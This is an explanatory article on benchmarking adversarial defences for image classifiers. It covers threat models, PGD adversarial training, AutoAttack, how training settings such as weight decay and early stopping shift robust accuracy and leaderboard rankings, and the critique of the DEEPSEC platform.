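# Why reference implementations matter when benchmarking adversarial defences that are sensitive to hyperparameters

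## What does a benchmark of adversarial defences measure?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term and showed that changes too small for a person to notice could switch an image classifier's prediction almost at will. A defence is a training method, an input transformation or a change to the model that is meant to keep accuracy up on such inputs. Researchers have published hundreds of defended models. Benchmarks rank them by attacking each model on the same test images and recording its robust accuracy, which is the share of images it still classifies correctly. Robust accuracy depends on the idea behind the defence, but also on what the attacker is allowed to do, how well the attack works, how the model was trained and whose code was used to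 train it.

Most comparisons use one of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat and truck. The version of ImageNet used in benchmarks has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Its photographs vary in size, and models commonly take a crop of 224 by 224 pixels as input. At that size, one pass over the ImageNet training set covers more than a thousand times as many pixels as one pass over CIFAR-10's.

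### The threat model and the score

A score means little until the benchmark fixes what the attacker may do. That statement is the threat model, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal is often any wrong answer at all, though a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and knows how the defence works, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and look at what comes back. Capabilities usually come down to a limit on the size of the change. The most widely studied limit is the ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") bound, which caps the largest change to any single pixel value:

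$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon$$

δ is the perturbation, the array of numbers that the attacker adds to the image, j runs over every pixel value in every colour channel, and ε is the budget. Stored pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most 8 levels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which describes a widely used public leaderboard, sets the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The project also keeps leaderboards for the ℓ2 bound, which limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of its largest entry. Real attackers need not respect either limit. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the simple bounds, arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

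Under the ℓ∞ bound, the robust accuracy of a classifier f on N test images is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\big]$$

where y_i is the correct label of image x_i, and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The trouble lies in the words "for every". A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and within a budget of 8 levels each can take up to 17 settings, so there are up to 17 to the power 3,072 perturbations to rule out. No shortcut works in general: as Croce and colleagues point out, the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

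Benchmarks therefore run attacks, which search the permitted perturbations for one that changes the prediction. Finding one proves that the image is vulnerable. When the search fails, the benchmark counts the image as robust, although a better search might have succeeded, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure.

For example, one CIFAR-10 network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With the same weights, its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a 20-step version of the seven-step attack.

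A weak or broken attack therefore makes a defence look better than it is. A badly chosen step size, too few steps or a bug causes vulnerable images to be counted as robust, and the error can't be detected from the resulting percentage. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable mistake in applying them.

Measuring robust accuracy on a sample of images adds statistical error. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 1,000 from the ImageNet validation set. For a single model with a robust accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about one percentage point on 10,000 images and about three on 1,000.

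### One step of adversarial training

The most successful family of defences trains the model on attacks. Mądry and colleagues wrote this procedure, adversarial training, as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, 𝒟 for the distribution of images and labels, and L for the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that increases the loss most, and in the outer minimisation, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner one with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient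 steps and brings the perturbation back within the budget after each one. A single training step then runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images, often 128, with their labels.
2. For each image, draw a random starting perturbation δ₀ with every entry between −ε and ε.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keep only its sign, move every pixel value by a step size α in that direction, and clip the result to the budget:

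$$\delta_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta_t,\,y),\ -\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon\big)$$

4. Repeat the third step a fixed number of times. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 levels with a budget of 8.
5. Add the final perturbation δ* to each image and update the weights on the altered batch. With learning rate η and batch size N, the update has the form that *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives:

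$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i^*,\,y_i)$$

The next batch starts from fresh perturbations because the weights have changed. Seven attack steps add seven gradient computations to each update, so training takes roughly eight times as much compute as usual, which matters a great deal on ImageNet.

The weight update treats the perturbation as a constant even though it depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at a true maximum of the inner problem can be used to reduce the outer loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold, because their networks are not continuously differentiable and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. How good the approximation is depends on how the experimenter set up the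 attack, and the model trains on the perturbations that attack produces.

The recipe leaves a good deal open. The table lists the main choices, with values from published work on CIFAR-10.

| Setting | What it controls | Published choices |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: step size | How far each pixel value moves per step | Commonly 2/255 |
| Attack: number of steps | How long the search runs | 7 or 10 |
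| Attack: starting point | Where in the budget the search begins | Uniform over the whole budget, or small Gaussian noise around the original image |
| Training: weight decay | How strongly each update shrinks the weights towards zero | 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005 |
| Training: schedule | The learning rate, when it falls, and the number of epochs (passes over the data) | Starting rates from 0.01 to 0.3; 30 to 300 epochs |
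| Training: stopping point | Which epoch's weights become the final model | The last epoch, or an earlier one |
| Training: batch-normalisation mode | Which statistics the network uses while PGD runs | "Train" or "eval" |

Most of the training values come from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), in which Pang, Yang and colleagues tabulated the settings of 21 methods. They found that the settings were highly inconsistent, even between papers that used the same network architecture, and that a slightly different weight decay alone could reduce robust accuracy by more than 7 points.

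The stopping point matters because, as *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found, robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines. An experimenter who keeps the last epoch therefore gets a different model from one who keeps the best epoch of the same run. The sound way to find the best epoch is to check each one on separate validation images, since choosing by the test images inflates the final score.

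Batch-normalisation mode is the most obscure item on the list. Batch normalisation is a layer that rescales a network's internal values by their mean and variance. In train mode, it takes those statistics from the current batch and also updates a running average, which the finished model uses at test time. In eval mode, it uses the stored average without updating it. PGD passes each batch through the network several times before the weights change, and either mode runs without an error message. Pang and colleagues recommend eval mode, because in train mode every half-finished perturbation affects the running average. Rice and colleagues used train mode, as did Mądry and colleagues. TRADES, a popular 2019 variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness, used eval mode.

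### AutoAttack

Anyone who benchmarks models with PGD has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the starting point again, this time for the attack that produces the score. Croce and Hein (2020) tried to remove that choice in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They found that PGD fails when its fixed step size suits the model badly. It also fails when the model is so confident that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, which leaves the search with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any predictions.

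Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a set of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model. The first is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that starts at twice the budget and halves whenever progress stalls. The second runs the same search against nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss that is a ratio of differences between output scores, so rescaling the scores does not change it. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tests random changes using the model's output scores, for up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

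Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random component. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, where it was 0.03 points higher. For 13 models, it was lower by more than 10 points. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, but several other defences fell to nearly zero.

Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test on RobustBench, and it still is, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models and 30 ImageNet models on the site's ℓ∞ leaderboards. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images.

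Fixed settings remove one source of error, but an AutoAttack score is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) cut one defence's score on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 29.52% with an attack designed around its mechanism.

### Other kinds of defence

Not every defence changes the training. Dong and colleagues sort the alternatives into broad groups, which can overlap:

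- Input transformation alters the image before the model receives it, for instance by JPEG compression, in the hope of destroying the perturbation.
- Randomisation adds chance to the input or the model, for instance by resizing each image at random, so that the attacker's gradients become unreliable.
- Model ensembles combine the predictions of several networks.
- Certified defences come with a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction on particular images.

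A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. Croce and colleagues note that the lower bound is often far below the accuracy measured under attack. They exclude randomised models, models with zero gradients, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input from RobustBench, which makes the leaderboard more reliable but less comprehensive. These designs can defeat standard attacks without making the model much more robust, so each needs its own attack.

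### Three ways to obtain a model

Researchers running a benchmark need a working copy of a defence before they can attack it. The easiest to use is a checkpoint, the saved weights of a model that the authors have already trained. Every training decision in the table above is fixed in those weights, so the researchers only have to get their own attack right. Without a checkpoint, they can train a new model with the reference implementation, the code that the authors released together with the settings they used. The new model will differ a little from the original even though the training procedure is the same, because training involves chance.

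The remaining option is a reimplementation, which is code for the published method that somebody else writes, usually from the paper. Whoever writes it has to supply every setting the paper leaves out. Papers leave out many, which Carlini and colleagues blame partly on conference page limits, often eight pages. They regard released source code as "the definitive reference for the algorithm". They also report that the team that examined the defences from one 2018 conference spent five times longer rewriting them than attacking them. Even after that work, a reimplementation may not match the original. Errors in a rewritten attack tend to raise a defence's score, while errors in rewritten training code more often lower it, and a reader who has only the final percentage cannot detect either.

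## How much can training settings change a defence's score?

Pang and colleagues measured how much robust accuracy depends on settings that papers treat as routine. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ordinary PGD adversarial training, changed one setting at a time, and attacked each finished model with a budget of 8/255. Most of the results come from ResNet-18, a fairly small network of 18 layers, and WRN-34-10, which has 34 layers, each ten times as wide as usual. The baseline recipe used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a starting learning rate of 0.1, batches of 128 images, a weight decay of 0.0005 and 110 epochs. They kept the checkpoint from each run that had the highest accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack (PGD-10).

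Pang and colleagues surveyed 21 published methods, of which nine used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, and only two methods stopped training early. The papers omitted some of these settings, which the researchers had to find in the code.

The table gives the main effects they found, each measured against the baseline recipe.

| Change to the recipe | Network | Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
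|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.0005 → 0.0001 | WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | 52.19 → 46.43 | 86.07 → 85.87 |
| SGD → AdamW, another optimiser | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.51 → 42.39 | 82.52 → 81.68 |
| Batch size 128 → 512, same learning rate | WRN-34-10 | PGD-10 | 56.60 → 50.17 | 86.07 → 86.29 |
| Batch size 128 → 512, learning rate also × 4 | WRN-34-10 | PGD-10 | 56.60 → 55.49 | 86.07 → 86.47 |
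| Training attacks cut short in early epochs | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.51 → 46.04 | 82.52 → 86.56 |
| Label smoothing 0 → 0.3 (less certain target labels) | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.51 → 49.24 | 82.52 → 82.51 |
| Batch normalisation in eval mode during PGD | WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | 52.19 → 51.93 | 86.07 → 87.38 |
| Learning rate rises from zero over 10 epochs | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.51 → 48.26 | 82.52 → 82.45 |
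| Perturbation budget rises from zero over 10 epochs | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.51 → 48.44 | 82.52 → 82.64 |

The paper's abstract reports that changing weight decay can lower accuracy under attack by more than 7 points. That figure comes from the PGD-10 attack, where accuracy fell from 56.60% to 49.45%. Under AutoAttack, the drop was 5.8 points. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by only 0.2 points, so someone who reimplements a defence and checks it only on those images would see nothing wrong.

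Batch size is easy to change without much thought, since a larger batch makes better use of a large graphics processor. Quadrupling it lowered the score by 6.4 points when the learning rate stayed the same, and by 1.1 points when the learning rate rose in proportion. The six-point gap between optimisers may come partly from a poor choice of learning rate, because Pang and colleagues ran AdamW from only one starting learning rate, 0.0001.

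The last three rows are close to null results. Across six architectures, the batch-normalisation mode changed AutoAttack accuracy by no more than 0.34 points in either direction, although eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Warming up the learning rate or the perturbation budget had almost no effect. Many of the details that papers leave out are therefore harmless, but readers can't tell which ones from a paper's text.

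Implementations can also differ in several settings at once. TRADES used a weight decay of 0.0002 and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005, and the two also differed in batch-normalisation mode and in the starting point of their training attacks. Pang and colleagues put the difference between the two configurations at about 5 points. Weight decay accounts for most of that difference, because raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 with everything else fixed increased PGD-10 accuracy from 52.08% to 56.60%. But with certain activation functions, such as tanh, a weight decay of 0.0005 made the models much worse, and Pang and colleagues had to use a tenth of that value.

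### Why adversarial training reacts so strongly

Much of the sensitivity comes from robust overfitting, the late decline in robust accuracy that Rice and colleagues found. They trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut but dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on the adversarial training examples was still falling. The network was getting better at resisting attacks on the images it had seen and worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Extra epochs rarely hurt ordinary training this way, but in adversarial training the habit of training for as long as possible substantially lowers robust accuracy.

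Robust accuracy also fell from its peak on other datasets, by 6.6 points on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a publicly released model with the same settings. Its robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%, averaged over the last five epochs.

The choice of checkpoint therefore affects robust accuracy as much as many new defences do. Standard adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack, while the TRADES paper had reported 56.6% with the same architecture and attack. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the gains reported for newer methods over plain PGD training. TRADES itself depended on early stopping, since its code cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped at epoch 76. When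 Rice and colleagues ran that code for longer, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4%. A reimplementation of TRADES that misses the stopping rule could lose more than six percentage points.

Choosing the checkpoint on validation images lowers the score very little. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images for this and, with a smaller network, scored 53.1%, against 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. They also tried other standard remedies for overfitting, including penalties on the weights, masking out part of each image, and blending pairs of images, but none beat early stopping on its own. Extra unlabelled data helped, but only in combination with early stopping.

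Weight decay, the learning rate and the number of epochs all affect how closely a network fits its training examples, so they matter a lot when overfitting is severe. Pang and colleagues found that networks with a low weight decay learned faster at first and began to overfit sooner. But overfitting can't be the whole reason for their lower robust accuracy. When the team cut the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45, before overfitting set in, the low-decay networks reached the same clean accuracy as the others and still had lower robust accuracy.

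The rest probably has to do with margins, the distances between images and the nearest points where the prediction changes. An image counts towards clean accuracy if it is on the correct side of the decision boundary, but it counts towards robust accuracy only if every permitted perturbation of it is there too. A small shift of the boundary can therefore make many images vulnerable to attack without changing any clean predictions. Pang and colleagues plotted slices through the decision boundary and found wider margins at a weight decay of 0.0005 than at the lower values.

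The perturbation budget also matters. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is fairly mild at 2/255 and becomes more severe as the budget approaches 8/255. Researchers still disagree about its cause. Some trace it to noisy labels and others to differences in loss between individual training images.

The settings of the training attack also affect the score. Cutting training attacks short in the early epochs raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy by four points and lowered its PGD-10 score only slightly, from 53.58% to 53.22%. Its AutoAttack score fell by 2.5 points. The change would therefore have looked like an improvement in a benchmark that used only PGD-10.

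### How a wrong setting reverses a ranking

These effects are large compared with the gaps between defences on a leaderboard. The four best earlier models that Pang and colleagues listed, all using no extra data and a budget of 8/255, had AutoAttack scores of 53.74%, 53.51%, 53.42% and 52.84%, so less than one point separated first from fourth. Changing the weight decay of PGD training from 0.0005 to 0.0002, both commonly used values, lowered WRN-34-10's score by 3.5 points. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0005, it averaged 53.94% on WRN-34-10, ahead of all four.

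Their figures also show how a benchmark can get the order of two defences wrong. Suppose that it compares TRADES with plain PGD training, both on WRN-34-10 and both with batch normalisation in train mode. With a weight decay of 0.0005, TRADES scores 53.83% under AutoAttack and PGD training scores 52.19%. With 0.0002, they score 50.94% and 48.72%. The benchmark could report any of four results:

| | PGD training at 0.0005 (52.19%) | PGD training at 0.0002 (48.72%) |
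|---|---|---|
| **TRADES at 0.0005 (53.83%)** | TRADES leads by 1.64 | TRADES leads by 5.11 |
| **TRADES at 0.0002 (50.94%)** | PGD training leads by 1.25 | TRADES leads by 2.22 |

TRADES scores higher than PGD training whenever both use the same weight decay. If only TRADES uses the lower value, its score drops by 2.89 points, more than its true lead of 1.64, so PGD training appears better. If only PGD training uses the lower value, TRADES still ranks first, but its lead is three times too large. TRADES's released code uses the lower value, which is partly why Pang and colleagues object to benchmarking released code as it stands.

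The well-known early-stopping comparison by Rice and colleagues has the same flaw. They trained their PGD model with a weight decay of 0.0005 and compared it with a TRADES result obtained at 0.0002 (the bottom-left cell of the table). Early stopping explains most of the progress that earlier papers had reported over plain PGD training. But plain PGD training matched TRADES partly because of the difference in weight decay, and it does worse than TRADES when both methods use the same value.

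Using one value for every method can also be unfair. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) used 0.0005 for five of the six methods on WRN-34-10. The sixth, a variant of adversarial training called MART, did badly at that value when its weights were averaged over training, so the experiments kept the 0.0002 from MART's original paper.

### Settings and random seeds

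The random seed also affects the score, because it determines the initial weights, the order of the images and the starting points of the attacks. Its effect is much smaller than those above. When Pang and colleagues trained their improved TRADES model five times, the standard deviation of its AutoAttack accuracy was 0.10 points at a budget of 8/255 and 0.24 points at the slightly smaller budget of 0.031. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.18 points over five runs of standard adversarial training with ResNet-18, and *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports 0.15 points over five runs on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100. The spread can be wider, as in *Robustifying $\ell_\infty$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021), where two variants of a method that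 defends against several kinds of perturbation at once had standard deviations of 0.61 and 0.74 points over four runs.

The attack is also partly random, but this affects the score less. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four trained models and got nearly identical scores.

If a single run's score has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.28. The gaps between the leading models of 2020 were 0.09 and 0.23 points, both smaller than that, so chance alone could have produced them. Averaging over more runs would settle such cases, but it would not correct for a wrong weight decay, which lowers every run's score by about the same amount.

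Knowing the usual spread also helps to detect when something is wrong. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with its original weight decay and eval mode, the model scored 51.85% at a budget of 0.031. The original TRADES checkpoint scores 53.08%. The 1.2-point gap is about five times the larger of their two standard deviations, so some other difference in training, perhaps the schedule, is a more likely cause than chance.

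Certified robustness, by contrast, can vary widely with the seed alone. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changing only the seed. All ten reached about 99.4% clean accuracy. Le and Cao then ran a verifier, a program that tries to certify predictions, on 100 test images. At one perturbation budget, it certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. These networks had no adversarial training, and Le and Cao chose budgets in the range where the share of provable images falls steeply, so the result is a poor guide to accuracy under attack for adversarially trained models. For certified defences, though, it suggests that a single training run is very weak evidence.

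### Settings that take effect at test time

Some defences have important settings that are not used in training. The main example is diffusion purification, which cleans each image before the classifier receives it. The defence adds random noise to the image to mask the attacker's perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned to turn noise into realistic images step by step.

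The amount of noise, usually written as a time t*, is a key hyperparameter according to *NADD* (2026). Too little noise leaves some of the adversarial perturbation in place, while too much may cause the diffusion model to rebuild the image as something else, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer even without an attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization* (2023) concludes that robustness "heavily relies" on this choice, and *TARO* (2026) still describes the same trade-off.

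In the *ADBM* (2024) experiments, increasing the number of noise-adding steps steadily lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy. The effect of using fewer noise-removing steps depended on the sampling procedure. With DDPM, a common procedure, it markedly reduced both clean and robust accuracy, while with DDIM, another common one, it slightly reduced clean accuracy and had no significant effect on robustness. Swapping one sampler for the other to save time could therefore change how the defence responds to its other settings.

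A defender can also purify an image several times in a row. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that each additional round raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. The best attack simulated the same number of rounds as the defence when the defence used one or two, but only two rounds when it used three, and three when it used five. Anyone who alters the defence in a benchmark therefore has to tune the attack again, or a badly matched attack may make the defence look more robust than it is.

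Checkpoints are less helpful for reproducing a purification defence than for reproducing adversarial training, because the weights of the classifier and the diffusion model don't record the noise level or the number of purification rounds. Anyone who downloads both models for a benchmark still needs the original code or a very detailed paper. There is often no single correct value for these settings. Ranking defences by robust accuracy alone favours heavier purification, even if it lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

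### What newer and larger models show

Most of the measurements so far come from convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 in 2020. Later work, some of it on much larger datasets, confirms that training settings matter a great deal. But the best values, and some of the findings that a setting had no effect, apply less generally.

Training settings for CIFAR-10 have partly converged. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses a weight decay of 0.0005 and a 110-epoch schedule from Pang and colleagues, but switches to 200 epochs for comparison with leading methods, which use 200 by default. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) also uses a weight decay of 0.0005 and 110 epochs, but with batches of 256 and much earlier cuts in the learning rate. It selects checkpoints by robust accuracy on held-out data, as Rice and colleagues recommended.

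There is no such agreement on ImageNet. For XCiT, a type of vision transformer, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) got its best results with a weight decay of 0.5, ten times the value used for ordinary training. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, used 0.05 and also tried 0.5. Raising it to 0.5 reduced robust accuracy at 4/255 from 47.5% to 27.5% for ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, and from 44.0% to 37.2% for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. Their paper states that varying weight decay around the default has no impact, which is true of the lower value they tried, 0.005, but clearly not of 0.5.

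The two recipes differ in data augmentation, which randomly alters training images to make them more varied. The XCiT recipe had removed heavy augmentation, and the XCiT paper suggested that a large weight decay made up for its absence. Singh and colleagues kept heavy augmentation, so the same weight decay may have been too large for their recipe. If so, copying one setting from a good recipe into another can give worse results than keeping the default.

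The training scheme as a whole had an even larger effect. Singh and colleagues adversarially trained a standard ConvNeXt-T from random weights for 50 epochs and got a robust accuracy of 37.1%. Starting from a network already trained on clean images added 4.5 points, heavy augmentation added 4.9, and training for 300 epochs added 2.1, which brought robust accuracy to 48.6% without changing the architecture. Training a ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation failed, so the gain from augmentation depended on the pretrained start.

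Their results also contain a reversal on ImageNet, this time between architectures. Both networks had a small convolutional block at the input and started from pretrained weights. ViT-S led ConvNeXt-T by 44.3% to 42.2% with basic augmentation, but trailed it by 44.0% to 47.5% with heavy augmentation. The choice of augmentation therefore determined which architecture appeared more robust, and a comparison that used only one scheme would not have revealed this.

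Warming up the perturbation budget made no difference in Pang and colleagues' experiments, but in the XCiT recipe, raising it gradually over the first 20 epochs significantly improved both clean and robust accuracy. The effect can be far larger when researchers use adversarial training to adapt an ordinary pretrained network to a new task. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, tested this with six networks and five datasets. With a fixed budget of 4/255, a Swin transformer trained on a dataset of aircraft types reached only 7.7% clean accuracy and 4.8% robust accuracy. When the budget started at zero and rose gradually, the same network reached 73.8% and 32.0%.

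Ngnawé and colleagues attribute the failure to a delay in learning. Under a fixed budget, the network made no progress on the aircraft task until after epoch 30, which left little time to learn it. On Caltech, an easier dataset of everyday objects, progress began around epoch 10, and the schedule made almost no difference to the Swin transformer's robust accuracy. On a dataset of dog breeds, the schedule lowered that accuracy by 2.6 points. Finding that a setting has no effect for one network and task is therefore weak evidence that it can be ignored for another.

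The best value can even depend on the type of attack. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) treats tuning ordinary hyperparameters as a defence against two kinds of black-box attack. Transfer attacks build adversarial examples on a different model and then use them on the target, while query attacks build them using the target model's outputs. In one set of runs, a weight decay of 0.000004 gave 41% accuracy against transfer attacks and 26% against query attacks. Raising it to 0.00008 reduced accuracy against transfer attacks to 1% and increased accuracy against query attacks to 34%.

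One response is to tune every defence separately. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, concluded that no single set of values works everywhere. But tuning takes a lot of compute, because each trial requires another round of adversarial training. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, used about 50,000 GPU hours to test 19,208 configurations of three networks, one of them a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They trained the models first on clean images and then on adversarial ones, and asked whether both phases should share a learning rate, momentum and batch size.

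On average, the best configurations with separate values for the two phases had 5% less error under attack than the best without them. This reduction is relative, so an error of 60% would become 57%. Reductions reached 43% in cases where the first phase had fixed settings that suited the second badly. These runs lasted at most 16 epochs, and longer training might narrow the differences. Mendes and colleagues also found that one-step attacks, which need less compute, ranked settings much as full PGD training did. Using these attacks early in the search made tuning up to 2.1 times as efficient.

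The largest recent comparison, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), tuned each of its 1,440 combinations of pretrained network, loss, fine-tuning method and dataset. It criticises three earlier benchmarks for applying one set of hyperparameters to everything. With individual tuning, TRADES did better than standard adversarial training overall, most clearly on large networks, but the two were about equal on attention-based ones. The tuning was not quite equal, because the study fixed the total amount of computation instead of the number of trials, so networks that needed more computation to train got fewer attempts at finding good settings.

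## What goes wrong when a benchmark rewrites attacks and defences?

A benchmark that rewrites published methods can introduce errors through wrong training settings or faulty attack code, and faulty attack code affects every defence the benchmark tests. DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences on image classifiers, had both problems. Much of the argument about it took place publicly on GitHub, which hosts its code, so the mistakes and the replies are on record.

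In *DEEPSEC*, Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) tried to build one system for running many attacks and defences under the same conditions. This would have been useful because anyone proposing a defence at the time had to choose which attacks to test it with, and had little systematic evidence about which worked best. The team recoded well-known attacks and defences in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, with a common interface. Their experiments used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits.

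The team trained an undefended model for each dataset and picked clean images at random. They ran every attack on the undefended model and saved the resulting adversarial examples. They then made a defended version of the model with each defence, tested the defended models on the saved examples, and recorded how many each model classified correctly.

*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (Carlini, 2019) examined four of the attacks and one of the defences that DEEPSEC had rewritten, and found at least one significant flaw in each. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference, had accepted the DEEPSEC paper.

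### Attacks that missed vulnerable images

The simplest of the four attacks is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which amounts to a single PGD step of the full permitted size, taken from the unaltered image. An implementation needs only a few lines of code. On MNIST, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.3, Ling and colleagues reported that FGSM fooled their undefended model on 30.4% of images. Carlini wrote a separate version, ran it on the same model and got 66%. All four attacks had lower success rates than the comparison figures:

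| Attack | How it works | Success in DEEPSEC | Comparison figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step along the sign of the gradient | 30.4% | 66%, Carlini's version on the same model |
| JSMA | Large changes to a small number of selected pixels | 76% | 95%, official version in the CleverHans library |
| BIM | Many small FGSM steps | 75.6% | 100%, earlier published work |
| PGD | Many small steps, usually from a random start | 82.4% | 100%, earlier published work |

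The first two comparisons are the more convincing, because different code attacked the same network. The figures of 100% come from other researchers' networks.

In the FGSM result, an undefended model appeared to withstand the attack on 69.6% of images, but the true figure was at most 34%. A reader could have mistaken the difference for real robustness.

Chance does not explain a gap of that size. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's own FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 66% is almost five standard deviations above the average. Ling and colleagues also gave no error bars, and many of the differences they reported between attacks were too small to be meaningful given how much the results vary between runs.

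An early draft of the critique by Carlini describes how to check a suspect attack. DEEPSEC used PyTorch, while CleverHans supported only TensorFlow, another neural-network library, so Carlini had to transfer the trained weights. To rule out a transfer error, Carlini confirmed that the two copies gave the same prediction with the same confidence on every training and test image. CleverHans then generated adversarial examples on the TensorFlow copy, and Carlini fed them back into the original PyTorch model. They fooled both models equally often, so the fault had to lie in DEEPSEC's attack code.

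Adapting existing code is not enough to prevent errors. DEEPSEC adapted its version of the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) from CleverHans, but the two versions produced substantially different results when they attacked a solid black image, targeting each of the ten digits in turn. This test takes seconds and would have exposed the problem before anyone ran the benchmark.

Carlini objected that CleverHans already had working open-source versions of all these methods and that Ling and colleagues had not compared their own versions with them. He did not object to rewriting as such. Independent code can confirm that a published result is correct, and the 66% figure came from a rewrite.

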